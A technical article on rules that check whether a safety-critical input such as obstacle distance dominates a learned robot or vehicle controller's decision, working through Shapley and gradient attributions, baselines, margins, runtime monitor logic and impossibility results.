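# Safety rules that require one input, such as obstacle distance, to dominate a robot's decision, and their limits

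## What the rule checks, and why anyone would want it

A dominance rule is a hand-written check on the trained software that steers a robot or vehicle. It takes an explanation of one decision and tests whether the input that should matter most for safety, typically the distance to an obstacle, contributed the most. Suppose a mobile robot drives down a warehouse aisle and stops in front of a box. It may have braked because its range sensor detected something 1.5 metres ahead. Or, if a box stood at the same point in the aisle in every training run, it may have learned to stop at that point. Someone watching the robot couldn't tell which explanation was right until the box was moved.

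The rule is still a proposal. Nobody appears to have published a trial of this exact check on a deployed machine, so the arguments for and against it rely on related mathematical work and on studies of robots and driving models trained for other purposes.

### A safe stop for a bad reason

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that is trained rather than written by hand and turns sensor readings into driving or steering commands. Each quantity it receives, such as obstacle distance, the robot's speed or the direction to the goal, is an input (machine-learning papers say "feature"). Researchers also call the controller a policy, which *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) defines as a rule that maps each state to probabilities over the available actions.

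Controllers are usually trained by reinforcement learning or imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, the controller tries out actions, often in simulation, and receives a numerical reward for them. An algorithm adjusts the network to increase the total reward. In imitation learning, the algorithm adjusts the network until its commands match those of an expert driver. Neither procedure specifies which inputs the network should use. A robot rewarded for not hitting boxes gets the same reward for stopping short of one, whichever input made it stop. If position in the aisle predicts the box as well as the range sensor does, training can produce a controller that uses either or a blend of the two.

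The textbook case comes from image recognition. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who introduced the explanation method LIME in 2016, deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier labelled an animal a wolf when the picture contained snow. It would have scored very well on new photographs with the same pattern.

Good test results prove little when the tests contain the same coincidence as the training data. Moving the box would reveal the warehouse robot's reliance on aisle position, but an engineer has to suspect it first. Atakishiyev and colleagues repeat a list of four problems that machine learning brings to car software, and three are relevant here. Two training runs on the same data can produce different behaviour, the training data may miss safety-critical situations, and the measured error rate may not be reliable in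 practice. The fourth is that nobody can tell from the network why it made a decision.

Older driving systems made that last part easier. They split the job into perception, localisation, planning and control, so an engineer could check the perception stage's output and find "box, 1.5 metres". An end-to-end controller maps sensor input straight to commands, without a similar intermediate output to check. Engineers use attribution methods to try to recover some of that information.

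### Putting numbers on reasons

An attribution is a number for how much one input contributed to one decision, as measured by a stated method. The method has to be stated because methods differ. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain the whole policy, a particular sequence of events, or a single action. A dominance rule needs explanations of single actions. LIME and SHAP, two common tools for this, began as ways to explain classifiers, and researchers later applied them to learned agents.

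SHAP estimates Shapley values. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a coalition among its players. Here the players are the inputs and the winnings are the controller's command. The share of input *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where *N* is the set of all *n* inputs, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the command that the controller gives when it receives only the inputs in *S*. A neural network cannot run with inputs missing, so the analyst fills the gaps with reference values, called the baseline: the readings from an empty stretch of aisle, for instance. The bracket is then the change in the command when input *i* joins the group *S*. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before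 *i*. In words: reveal the inputs one at a time, note how far the command moves when the turn of *i* comes, and average over every order.

Suppose a robot uses two inputs, obstacle distance and position in the aisle, to choose a braking force from 0 to 1. At the baseline, a clear floor at the aisle's entrance, it does not brake. Changing only the distance to its real value produces a braking force of 0.7, changing only the position produces 0.1, and changing both produces 1. Distance adds 0.7 if it changes first and 0.9 if it changes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.8. Position's Shapley value is 0.2. Shapley values always add up to the full change in the command, which here is 1.

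A second robot has the middle figures swapped, so it brakes at 0.1 on distance alone and at 0.7 on position alone. With the box in its usual spot, it brakes exactly as hard as the first robot, but distance gets 0.2 of the credit and position gets 0.8. If the box is at the entrance instead, this robot brakes at 0.1 and probably hits it.

The exact calculation takes four runs of the controller for two inputs and about a million for twenty. SHAP, the software Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, therefore usually uses a sample of those runs or a shortcut.

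Gradient methods need less computation. They take the derivative of the command with respect to each input, which measures how fast the braking would change if the reading changed slightly. The calculation uses the same procedure as training and takes roughly one extra pass through the network. It can mislead when a command is at its limit. A robot that already brakes at full force would do the same with the box a centimetre nearer or farther, so the gradient for distance is zero even if distance is the entire cause of the stop.

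LIME makes many altered copies of the current readings, runs the controller on each copy, and fits a weighted sum to the results, with the copies closest to the original readings counting most. The weights in that sum are the attributions.

Each method measures something slightly different. A gradient covers tiny changes from the present readings, LIME covers a neighbourhood whose size the analyst picks, and a Shapley value covers the whole gap between the present readings and the baseline. The methods may therefore rank the inputs differently, and a dominance rule checks that ranking. There are also several ways to disturb an input. The patent application *Explaining Operation of a Neural Network* (2025) lists setting it to zero or to its mean, adding random noise, and substituting a random value from recorded data.

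*A Theoretical Framework For Explaining Reinforcement Learning With Shapley Values* distinguishes between explaining an agent's behaviour, its outcomes and its predictions, and an input may weigh heavily in one and little in another. An article whose abstract appears on the site of Duckietown, a robotics teaching platform, argues that explaining actions, the usual practice, reveals more about the neural network than about the agent and can attribute influence to irrelevant features. The command is still the natural target for a dominance rule because it moves the robot.

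### Judging the reason and judging the action

The dominance rule requires obstacle distance to have a larger attribution than any other input when an obstacle is close enough to matter. The ordinary alternative is a rule that the robot must stop if the obstacle is nearer than two metres.

The ordinary rule checks the situation (a reading of 1.5 metres) and the action (whether the robot stopped). Anyone can apply it without knowing that the robot has a neural network on board. A shield, the kind of safeguard that *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses, is similar in that it blocks or replaces an unsafe action regardless of what led to it. The dominance rule checks whether a particular input, such as obstacle distance, dominated the decision that led to the action.

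A robot can satisfy either the distance rule or the dominance rule and fail the other. The second robot above satisfies the distance rule because it stops at the usual spot, but it fails the dominance rule because position outweighs distance in its decision. Another robot might read a distance of 1.5 metres, give that reading by far the most weight, and speed up into a collision because training left it with a wrong response to short distances. That robot would still satisfy the dominance rule. The dominance rule therefore cannot replace a check on actions, and anyone who wants it has to show what it adds to such a check.

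A dominance rule could catch the second robot weeks earlier than the distance rule, during testing, while the box is still in its usual place and every stop looks like a success. The distance rule catches it only once the box has moved and the robot is already inside two metres. A dominance rule might also help with hazards for which nobody can write a clear threshold, though it is often just as hard to say which input should dominate in those cases.

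Choosing which input should dominate is harder than the warehouse example suggests. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a study of how robots can recover from wrongly learned rewards, includes a task in which a robot arm carries a fragile coffee cup over a table. The researchers asked the language model GPT-5.2 whether each of seven features was necessary, one at a time, including the distance to a human, the distance to a laptop and the tilt of the cup. A feature counts as necessary only if a typical person would expect that ignoring it "would commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome"; in unclear cases it does not count. This is also a sensible test for safety-critical inputs, but it doesn't rank the inputs that pass. The distance to the human and the tilt of a full cup could both plausibly pass, and a dominance rule allows only one input to dominate.

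### Where the idea comes from

*Right for the Right Reasons*, a 2017 paper by Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, gave the general aim its name. In its method, a person marks the inputs that a model should not use, and training then penalises large gradients on those inputs as well as wrong answers. Fairness auditors had already developed a similar check. They compute how much a protected attribute such as sex or race influences decisions, for example on loans, and object if the influence is large. Datta, Sen and Zick published measures of this kind in 2016. A dominance rule instead sets a minimum for one input's influence, which is more awkward than setting a maximum because the minimum keeps changing, as distance must outweigh whatever speed and goal direction contribute at that moment.

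Researchers first used attributions on learned agents to diagnose failures. *Understanding RL Vision* (2020) traced one failure of a game-playing agent to an obstacle that was briefly hidden from view. The paper also describes editing the network's weights to blind the agent to certain hazards, then checking which hazards made the edited agent fail. A dominance rule alone does not include this second step of changing something to see whether the explanation holds up.

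In the 2023 conference paper *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, an agent explains the reward it has learned, a tester signals whether the explanation passes, and failures lead to corrections. This procedure would be close to a dominance rule if a hand-written function replaced the tester and the agent explained its driving command instead of its reward.

Atakishiyev and colleagues complained in 2024 that work on explanations in driving had mostly aimed at public trust and had hardly explored safety. Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues reviewed the field in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024) and found five uses for explanations. A dominance rule would fit one of these, interpretable monitoring, if it ran on the vehicle, and another, interpretable validation, if engineers applied it before release.

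The rule may have been first stated for robots at Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms company. Iucci's thesis, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Risk Mitigation in Human-Robot Collaboration Scenarios* (2021), supervised there by Rafia Inam, Alberto Hata and Ahmad Terra, used explanations to expose weaknesses in a robot's policy. *BEERL* (Terra, Inam and Fersman, 2022) then aimed to explain learned agents from "both ends", meaning the inputs and the rewards.

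*Explaining Operation of a Neural Network*, filed in January 2023, describes a two-ended method of this sort in detail, and it includes something very like a rule. The user fills in a table of how relevant each input *should* be to each part of the reward, from 0 to 1. For a robot that sorts computer chips, a hole in the chip gets 0.9 for the task of recognising defective chips and a black spot gets 0.4. The "focus value" for reward part *j* is

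$$F_j=\frac{\sum_i M_{ij}N_{ij}}{\sum_i M_{ij}}$$

where *M* holds the measured attributions and *N* the user's table. If the hole receives 80% of the attribution, the focus value is 0.80; if it receives 20%, the value drops to 0.50. This amounts to a graded version of the dominance rule, without a pass mark. The application also judges a simulated lunar lander's network to be "performing well", partly because five of seven reward parts drew on the correct inputs. That is an inference from reasons to quality, and a count of safe landings would have been better evidence.

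Ericsson's interest seems to have since moved towards phone networks. Its *Trustworthy AI* recommends SHAP and LIME for finding the most important features and validating a model in telecom uses. Terra's doctoral thesis is about telecommunications, according to TECoSA's *Successful PhD Defence* (2026).

The closest early statement of such a rule for vehicles comes from patents by the company UMNAI. UMNAI's *Behavioral prediction and boundary settings, control and safety assurance* proposes using the influence of features to build rules that keep an autonomous system within safe boundaries. A condition on the explanation fires an event, which activates a trigger, which leads to an action such as stopping the vehicle or switching lanes. The networks it describes multiply each feature by its coefficient and add up the products to get the answer. Each product is that feature's attribution, so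 nobody has to estimate the attributions afterwards. A companion patent, UMNAI's *Behaviour modeling, verification, and autonomous actions and triggers*, describes the same chain, and the European record for *Behavior Modeling, Verification, and Autonomous Actions and Triggers* (2023) gives a priority date of 28 August 2020, some months before Iucci's thesis. An engineer could build an obstacle-distance rule from these parts, but the condition UMNAI gives for aircraft, "altitude is below threshold", tests an input rather than an attribution.

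## How to write such a rule precisely

A dominance rule fits on one line:

$$A(x)\;\Rightarrow\;\phi_k(x)>\phi_i(x)+m\quad\text{for every input } i\neq k$$

Here *x* stands for the current readings, and *A* is the applicability condition, a test on those readings that determines when the rule applies. The safety-critical input is *k*, each φ is an input's attribution, and *m* is the margin by which *k*'s attribution must at least exceed every other input's. For example, when the gap ahead is under 10 metres, distance must contribute at least 0.1 more to the braking command than any other input.

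A program that enforces the rule on a moving vehicle also needs a response to violations:

```
count = 0
at every control step:
    x = current readings
    command = controller(x)
    if applies(x):                    # e.g. gap under 10 m, vehicle moving
        phi  = attributions(controller, x, baseline)
        lead = phi[distance] - largest phi among the other inputs
        if lead <= margin:
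            count = count + 1
            log(x, command, phi)
        else:
            count = 0
    else:
        count = 0
    if count >= 10: stop, hand over to the operator, end
    if count >= 3:  command = slow_down(x)
    send(command)
```

The limits of 3 and 10 are placeholders. The slower command comes from separate code because the controller's command has just failed the check. The program ends at the hand-over because, if it kept running, the stationary vehicle would no longer meet the applicability condition, the count would return to zero, and the same controller would drive off again. During testing, an engineer would probably keep the logging and delete the interventions.

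In dangerous states, the shield in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* allows only the action with the lowest risk. The paper mentions a predefined fallback, such as halting, as an alternative. Halting requires working brakes but not the model of risks needed to choose the lowest-risk action. However, it is less suitable on a motorway than in a warehouse.

Most of the choices in the formula are in how φ is defined. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes attributions. It includes the output being explained, the grouping of inputs, the use of signed or absolute values, the baseline, the treatment of absent inputs and the sampling error. A dominance rule needs all of these, plus an applicability condition, a margin, a duration and a response, which an explanation doesn't need.

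### One decision, opposite verdicts

Suppose a delivery vehicle follows another one along a lane and sets its braking by

$$B=0.08\,(20-d)+0.05\,v+0.01\,g$$

where *d* is the gap in metres, *v* the vehicle's own speed in metres per second and *g* the bearing of its goal in degrees. With a gap of 8, a speed of 10 and a bearing of 15, the command is 1.61.

The attributions depend on the baseline the analyst compares this case with. At a baseline gap of 20, speed of 5 and bearing of 10, the vehicle would brake at 0.35. Because the formula is a weighted sum, each input's Shapley value is its coefficient times its change from the baseline, regardless of the order in which the inputs are revealed. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) uses nearly the same benchmark for linear models, coefficient times value, which amounts to a baseline of zero.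 With the baseline above, distance gets 0.96, speed 0.25 and bearing 0.05, which add up to 1.26, the difference between 1.61 and 0.35. Distance exceeds speed, the next largest, by 0.71, so the rule is satisfied.

If the baseline gap is changed from 20 to 10, the score for distance drops to 0.16 while the score for speed stays at 0.25, so the rule fails. The vehicle, the road and the braking command are unchanged.

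| Baseline gap, speed, bearing | Distance | Speed | Bearing | Verdict at margin 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 5, 10 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.05 | pass |
| 10, 5, 10 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.05 | fail |
| 0, 0, 0 | −0.64 | 0.50 | 0.15 | fail |

Many gradient implementations use the all-zero baseline in the last row, according to Sarpong and Commey. For an obstacle sensor, though, zero means that the robot is touching the obstacle. Compared with contact, a gap of 8 metres is a reason to brake less, so distance gets a negative number.

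With a baseline gap of 10 metres, at this speed and bearing, the robot can satisfy the rule only once the gap has shrunk below about 5.6 metres. Every decision between about 5.6 and 10 metres violates the rule, even if the robot brakes sensibly. This baseline still looks more reasonable, since it could be the typical gap in a crowded yard, or an engineer might choose it because the applicability condition starts there.

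Sarpong and Commey don't consider this a defect. They argue that different baselines answer different questions, and that problems arise only when a researcher doesn't state the baseline or presents the result as the one true attribution. That is reasonable for an explanation that a person will read, but less reassuring when the result can stop a vehicle, because stating the baseline doesn't settle which verdict to act on.

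A baseline gap of 20 metres is defensible here, because the rule is meant to test whether the obstacle made the vehicle brake, so the comparison should be with a road that has no obstacle. But a sensor's "nothing in range" reading might be 20 metres or 200, and each extra metre of baseline gap adds 0.08 to the attribution of distance. With a distant enough baseline, this controller would pass almost anywhere. The rule's author should therefore fix the baseline before looking at any test results.

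### The output to explain

The braking formula has a single output, but a controller trained by reinforcement learning usually has several. *A Theoretical Framework For Explaining Reinforcement Learning With Shapley Values* uses a method called SVERL to work out separate Shapley values for behaviour, outcomes and predictions.

Explaining behaviour means explaining the probability of the chosen action or, for a continuous command such as braking force, the average command. Explaining an outcome means explaining the return (the total future reward) the agent collects when it must act in the present state without some of its inputs. Explaining a prediction means explaining the estimate of the return. Here the analyst hides inputs only from the estimate, and the agent still drives with all of them.

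In the paper's road-sign example, a car reaches a junction where a sign points right and turns right. The sign influences the car's behaviour but contributes nothing to the outcome, because the road to the left is equally long and the car would have received the same reward by taking it.

A game of noughts and crosses shows how attributions for the outcome can differ from attributions for the prediction. The agent must block its opponent's line at once or lose, so the opponent's two marks get the highest attributions for the outcome. All nine squares get zero for the prediction, because both players are perfect and every game ends in a draw, so no square helps to predict the result.

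The same thing could happen to a good robot. If it avoids boxes so smoothly that it always reaches its goal on time, its predicted return is about the same with or without a box ahead. Distance then gets almost no credit for the prediction, even though it controls the steering, so a dominance rule on predicted return would reject the robot.

This is an easy mistake to make, because several published studies apply SHAP to the predicted return. *SafeRL-Lite* (Mishra, Vi and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library that does the same and is the closest thing to ready-made software for a dominance rule. The library explains Q-values, the returns that an agent expects from particular actions, and records which input matters most at each step. A separate part blocks or replaces unsafe actions, but it checks only the state and the action, not the attributions.

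The library's one test shows why the choice of output matters. An agent balanced a pole on a moving cart, with a safety limit of 0.5 on the cart's speed. The average SHAP values were 0.416 for the pole's angle, 0.312 for the pole's velocity, 0.192 for the cart's velocity and 0.065 for the cart's position. The cart's velocity, which the safety limit covers, ranked third, while violations of the limit fell during training. This ranking doesn't show that the agent ignored its speed, because a Q-value in this task mostly reflects how long the pole will stay up, and the averages include steps at which the cart was nowhere near its limit. A dominance rule for cart speed would need attributions for the chosen action at steps where the speed is close to 0.5.

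Explaining the action has its own problem when the actions are numbered. Suppose 0 means left, 1 straight ahead and 2 right. Shapley calculations average over possible readings, so a left turn and a right turn average to 1, or straight ahead, which could be directly into the box. SVERL avoids this by explaining the probability of each action.

### Filling in for an absent reading

An analyst can take replacement values from recorded driving instead of using one fixed baseline. The marginal method draws them from the whole record, while the conditional method draws them only from moments when the inputs not being replaced had their present values.

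Marginal replacement can produce impossible situations, such as a laser reading of 1 metre combined with a camera image of an empty floor. Such combinations never occurred in the controller's training, so its response to them may reveal little about how it normally decides. SVERL therefore mainly uses the conditional method.

The conditional method is probably the wrong choice for a dominance rule. In the road-sign example, the car follows the arrow and ignores the mileage printed next to it. But a right arrow always appears with 10 miles and a left arrow with 2, so either item is enough to identify the junction, and the conditional method gives each of them 0.25 of the credit for the turn. In the warehouse example, where the box never moved during training, the method can likewise give the same attributions to a robot that uses only distance and to one that uses only its place in the aisle.

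The marginal method gives zero credit to an input that the controller doesn't use. The SVERL paper plays down this advantage because trained networks tend to use every input at least a little. But a dominance rule compares sizes, so it matters a good deal whether a little-used input gets a little of the credit or half of it. A fixed baseline has the same advantage as the marginal method and the same problem with impossible combinations.

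When a rule uses recorded data, the verdict also depends on where the data were recorded. For a linear controller, marginal replacement gives the same attributions as a baseline set to the average reading. The vehicle in the table passes if it works in a yard where the gap averages 20 metres. If it moves to a yard where the average is 10 metres and the attributions are recomputed from the new record, it fails on the same decision with the same software. An engineer can prevent this by freezing the record along with the rule.

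### Signs and laser beams

A positive attribution means the input raised the output. The sign is meaningful only for a named action, since whatever raises the probability of turning right lowers the probability of turning left. The natural choice for the rule is the signed attribution for the action the controller chose, because the obstacle should have made the vehicle more likely to brake.

Absolute values lose that information. In the last row of the table they turn −0.64 into 0.64, distance leads speed by 0.14, and the rule passes although distance reduced the braking. Signed values have a gap too: if speed contributed −2 and distance 0.9, distance would have the largest signed number while speed did far more to set the command. A stricter version closes the gap by requiring distance to be positive and larger than the size of every other attribution:

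$$\phi_k(x)>|\phi_i(x)|+m\quad\text{for every } i\neq k$$

Obstacle distance often consists of many inputs. A laser scanner may supply 180 readings, one per degree. Suppose 60 of its beams hit the vehicle ahead and the 0.96 is split equally among them. Each beam's share is 0.016, less than the goal bearing's 0.05, so a rule that treats each beam as a separate input would fail a controller that brakes almost entirely because of the obstacle.

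Adding up the beams' attributions afterwards can overstate the scan's influence. If each of the 180 beams has a meaningless attribution of 0.002, positive or negative, their absolute values add up to 0.36, which is more than the attribution for speed. It is safer to treat the whole scan as a single player in the Shapley calculation, so that all 180 readings appear or disappear together. But the scan includes the side walls, so a robot that brakes because of a wall it recognises would still pass. The rule's author could group only the beams that hit the obstacle, but would then need a second program to pick them out correctly at every step.

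Grouping also makes the calculation possible. Exact Shapley values take about 6 × 10⁵⁴ runs of the controller when the 180 beams, speed and bearing are all separate players, but only eight when the scan is one player. Another option is to train a second network to output the Shapley values directly, as Beechey and Şimşek (2025) do in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*. This moves most of the computing from decision time to training. They prove that a sufficiently flexible network, trained to the optimum, gives exact values in every state the controller visits. The proof doesn't cover states the controller never visits, and near-collisions are among the states a good controller visits least.

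### Thresholds, margins and duration

The rule's author also has to decide where the applicability condition begins. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* trains a small decision tree to sort states into risk categories by testing features such as the distance to the unsafe region. The rule's author could use such a tree as the condition, or write one by hand, such as "gap under 10 metres".

Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, point out that a threshold set from a statistic such as the median can separate nearly identical situations if many readings lie close to it. For example, if a vehicle usually keeps a gap of about 10 metres, a rule with a median threshold would repeatedly switch on and off. They instead train a decision tree for each input and set thresholds at the values that best separate the agent's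 actions. This works well for describing an agent, but it would be circular for a safety rule, because a vehicle that reacts too late would get a rule that takes effect too late.

The margin has to be larger than the error in the attributions. Software that estimates them by sampling gives slightly different numbers each time, even for the same decision. If distance and speed each have a standard error of 0.05 and the errors are independent, the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.07, so a lead of 0.1 could easily be due to sampling error. A margin of 0.14, two standard errors, would be a more sensible minimum. Sarpong and Commey want researchers to report the number of samples, the random seeds and the variance, and the author of a rule needs those figures to choose *m*.

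A margin also helps when a controller ignores everything in front of it. Every input then has an attribution near zero, and without a margin, distance might rank first by only 0.001. The author can also set the margin as a share of the total attribution. Distance has 76% of the total in the first row of the table and 35% in the second, so requiring half would give the same verdicts as before. Shares become unstable when positive and negative attributions nearly cancel, as in the last row, where the total is 0.01.

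Requiring several violations in a row filters out momentary noise, but the vehicle keeps moving while they accumulate. At ten decisions per second, the three violations in the pseudocode take up to 0.3 seconds, during which a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second covers up to 3 metres of an 8-metre gap. A low violation limit suits a gentle response such as slowing down, and a full stop can require more violations. The monitor also has to finish each calculation before the next decision is due, and whether it can depends on the measured speed of the attribution software.

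### Scoring a rule on recorded decisions

Engineers can test the rule on a log of past decisions before connecting it to the brakes. *ExSum* (2022) offers suitable measures for this. It comes from research on language models, where people looked at a few attributions, concluded something like "the model pays attention to negative words", and never tested the claim. ExSum turns such a claim into a rule with two parts. An applicability function selects the cases the claim covers, and a behaviour function gives the range in which their attributions should fall. The range can be "higher than all the others", which makes the rule a dominance rule.

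For a dominance rule the range *R(x)* is everything above the largest competing attribution plus the margin. The three measures are then

$$\text{coverage}=\Pr[A(x)],\qquad \text{validity}=\Pr[\phi_k(x)\in R(x)\mid A(x)]$$

$$\text{sharpness}=1-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\Pr(\phi'\in R(x))\mid A(x)\bigr]$$

where φ′ is an attribution picked at random from the whole log. Coverage is the share of decisions to which the rule applies, and validity is the share of those that satisfy it. Sharpness is high when few attributions would land in the required range by chance.

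Suppose a log holds 10,000 decisions, the gap is under 10 metres in 1,200 of them, and distance leads by the margin in 1,080 of those. Coverage is then 12% and validity is 90%. In the braking example with the 20-metre baseline, distance's attribution has to exceed 0.35, which is speed's 0.25 plus the 0.10 margin. If a fifth of all attributions in the log are above 0.35, the sharpness for that decision is 80%. The rule's sharpness is the average of the sharpness values for all 1,200 decisions with a gap under 10 metres.

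Improving one of these measures can worsen another. Lowering the margin can only raise validity, but it reduces sharpness. Limiting the rule to gaps under 2 metres may also raise validity, but it shrinks coverage to a handful of decisions. Anyone who reports that a controller "satisfies the rule 99% of the time" should therefore also report sharpness and coverage.

Low validity also means something different for a safety rule. ExSum's rules describe a model, so low validity means that the description is wrong and should be rewritten. A dominance rule states what the controller should do, so low validity may mean either that the controller is wrong or that the rule's author chose a poor baseline, and the score can't distinguish the two. A score of 90% also doesn't show where the other 120 decisions occurred. They might be scattered at random or all come from one corner of the yard where the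 vehicle has memorised a parked van.

*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) later made such rules more formal by introducing a specification language for image classifiers. A developer can specify that whenever the model predicts "truck", the concept "wheels" must be stronger than the concept "ears". The language can also require one concept to be stronger than all the others on a list. A model satisfies a specification only if the specification holds for every input in a stated set, which in ExSum's terms is a validity of 100%.

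The language's comparisons closely resemble a dominance rule, but they compare how strongly each concept is present in the network's internal representation of the picture, not how much it contributed to the answer. A follow-up study, *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025), gives an idea of how much that matters. It splits a classifier into the part that builds the representation and the final layer that picks the label, and traces about 60% of ordinary misclassifications to the final layer. In those cases, the representation was probably good enough for the right answer.

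Hu and colleagues also did not require comparisons between concepts to hold every time. They measured how often each of 324 comparisons held for correctly and incorrectly classified pictures, then flagged new pictures whose pattern was closer to that of the incorrect ones. This detected errors with about 80% accuracy. The method does not need a hand-picked dominant concept, but it does need a supply of known errors, which vehicle developers would prefer not to collect on the road.

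Other researchers derive the rules from the explanations. *CFIRE* (2025) combines explanations of single predictions into general rules and checks how well each rule agrees with the inputs that those explanations marked as important. *ExplainReduce* (2025) picks a small set of explanations and measures coverage as the share of cases that at least one of them explains well enough. Terra and colleagues count the recorded states that fit none of their generated conditions. An engineer could use these tools to find which input dominates in which situations before writing a dominance rule. The tools would describe reliance on a memorised parking spot as faithfully as a proper response to distance, so the engineer would still have to specify which input should dominate.

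## What mathematics shows about the rule's blind spots

A dominance rule can misjudge even a controller as simple as the delivery vehicle's braking formula:

$$B=0.08\,(20-d)+0.05\,v+0.01\,g$$

When the distance is 8, the speed 10 and the bearing 15, and their baselines are 20, 5 and 10, distance scores 0.96, speed 0.25 and bearing 0.05, so the rule is met at a margin of 0.1. Some changes to the formula cause the rule to fail without changing the braking, while others make the vehicle dangerous even though the rule is still met.

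### Shared credit, wrong direction and a brake at its limit

Several range sensors can also split credit, as a laser scanner does. If four sensors all read 8 metres and each has a weight of 0.02, each gets a credit of 0.24, so speed leads with 0.25 although the vehicle brakes as before. With three sensors, each would get 0.32, but its lead of 0.07 over speed would still be too small to pass the rule. Equal sensors also tie with one another, so none could lead by a margin even if the vehicle ignored its speed.

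Summing the group repairs this, since 4 × 0.24 is 0.96 again, but only with some attribution methods. Suppose the controller uses only the nearest of the four readings, a common precaution against a dead sensor. Shapley values still give each sensor 0.24, because the first sensor revealed in the calculation moves the nearest reading from 20 to 8 metres and receives the full 0.96, and each sensor is equally likely to be first. A method that needs less computation, resetting one sensor at a time, gives all four sensors zero because the other three still read 8, so the sum is also zero. Switching the whole group at once, as with the laser scan, avoids this, but the rule's author has to know which inputs belong to the group. If a network gets three quarters of its distance information from the size of the car ahead in a camera image, the range sensor is left with 0.24, and the vehicle fails the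 rule even though it is braking for the obstacle.

Reversing the sign of the distance term changes the command to −0.96 + 0.50 + 0.15 = −0.31, so the vehicle releases the brake because something is close. Distance gets −0.96, so the signed rule catches the reversal, while a rule on absolute values passes it with the same lead of 0.71 as before. A response that is merely too weak is harder to catch. If every coefficient in the original formula is halved, the vehicle brakes at only 0.805, but distance still leads by 0.355 and the formula passes both versions of the rule. Dividing the original coefficients by ten reduces the lead to 0.071, which fails if the required margin is 0.1. Distance still has 76% of the total, though, so the formula passes a rule that requires half the total.

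Gradients fall to zero when a brake is at its limit. If *B* cannot exceed 1, the vehicle in the example is already at that limit, so the inputs tie at zero and a gradient-based rule fails. After three such steps in a row, the monitor program given earlier would replace a full emergency stop with the fallback's command to slow down.

Shapley values handle the cap better. They are 0.50 for distance, 0.125 for speed and 0.025 for bearing, which add up to 0.65, the rise in braking from 0.35 to the cap. Speed gets half of its former 0.25 because distance is added before it in half of the possible orders, and the brake is then already at its limit. Integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the present readings, give almost the same numbers (0.495, 0.129 and 0.026). The decision still satisfies the rule, but distance's lead over speed has shrunk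 from 0.71 to 0.375, so a margin tuned on gentle braking may be too strict for emergency stops.

### Unsafe decisions that pass and safe ones that fail

Dominance isn't sufficient for a safe decision, because an attribution measures how strongly the controller used a reading, not whether the reading was right. If the sensor mistakes a cloud of steam for an object 2 metres away, distance gets an attribution of 1.44 and clearly dominates, but the vehicle brakes hard on an empty road. Overestimating the distance is worse. If the real gap is 2 metres and the sensor reads 9, distance gets 0.88 and the decision satisfies the rule, but the vehicle brakes at 1.53 instead of 2.09. If the sensor reads 12, the rule doesn't even apply, because its applicability condition uses the same faulty reading.

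Distance doesn't have to dominate for a controller to be safe, either. A vehicle travelling at speed *v* that must stop within a gap *d* needs a steady deceleration of *v*²/(2*d*), and a controller that commanded exactly this would be hard to fault. At 10 metres per second with a gap of 8 metres, it commands 6.25 metres per second squared, against 0.625 at the baseline. Changing only the speed from its baseline value gives 2.5, and changing only the gap gives 1.56. The Shapley values are therefore 3.28 for speed and 2.34 for distance, so the textbook braking law fails the dominance rule. At this speed, distance contributes more than speed only when the gap is under 5 metres. Because the law squares the speed, speed should matter more as the vehicle goes faster.

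Traffic lights are a simpler example of the same problem. Suppose the first formula has an extra term of 1.5 for a red light, and the vehicle stops behind another one at a junction. The light is then credited with 1.5 and distance with only 0.96, so the rule rejects the stop even though the vehicle was right to make it.

Designers can exempt red lights and high speeds from the rule, but each exemption reduces the share of decisions it covers. Treating speed and distance as one group is simpler and lets the braking law satisfy the rule, but a vehicle that brakes based on speed alone would also satisfy it.

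### One attribution, two behaviours

The problem is more general than a few badly chosen formulas, as a second controller illustrates. Its distance term is 0.12(20 − *d*) for gaps above 10 metres and 0.12*d* for gaps below. The term is 0.96 at 8 metres and zero at 20 metres, the same as in the original formula, and the command, the Shapley values and the verdict are also identical. But as the gap closes from 8 metres, this controller eases off the brakes while the original brakes harder. At the same speed and bearing, the signed rule would keep passing this controller until the gap was under 3 metres, about 0.3 seconds from impact.

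The reverse can also happen. A third controller matches the original at every gap below 15 metres, but above that its distance term climbs again, to 0.80 at 20 metres, perhaps because its trainers wanted caution when a 20-metre reading might mean a dead sensor. Distance now scores only 0.96 − 0.80 = 0.16, which is less than speed, so the vehicle fails the rule even though its behaviour near obstacles hasn't changed.

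Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such pairs exist for every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the present output and the average output at the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of terms that each depend on a single input, an input's attribution depends only on its own term. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

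Imagine an inspector who sees only the attributions and must decide whether a controller eases off as an obstacle gets closer. Sensitivity is the chance of catching a controller that does, and specificity is the chance of clearing one that doesn't, each taken for the controller on which the inspector does worst. The theorem is that, for any complete and linear method,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

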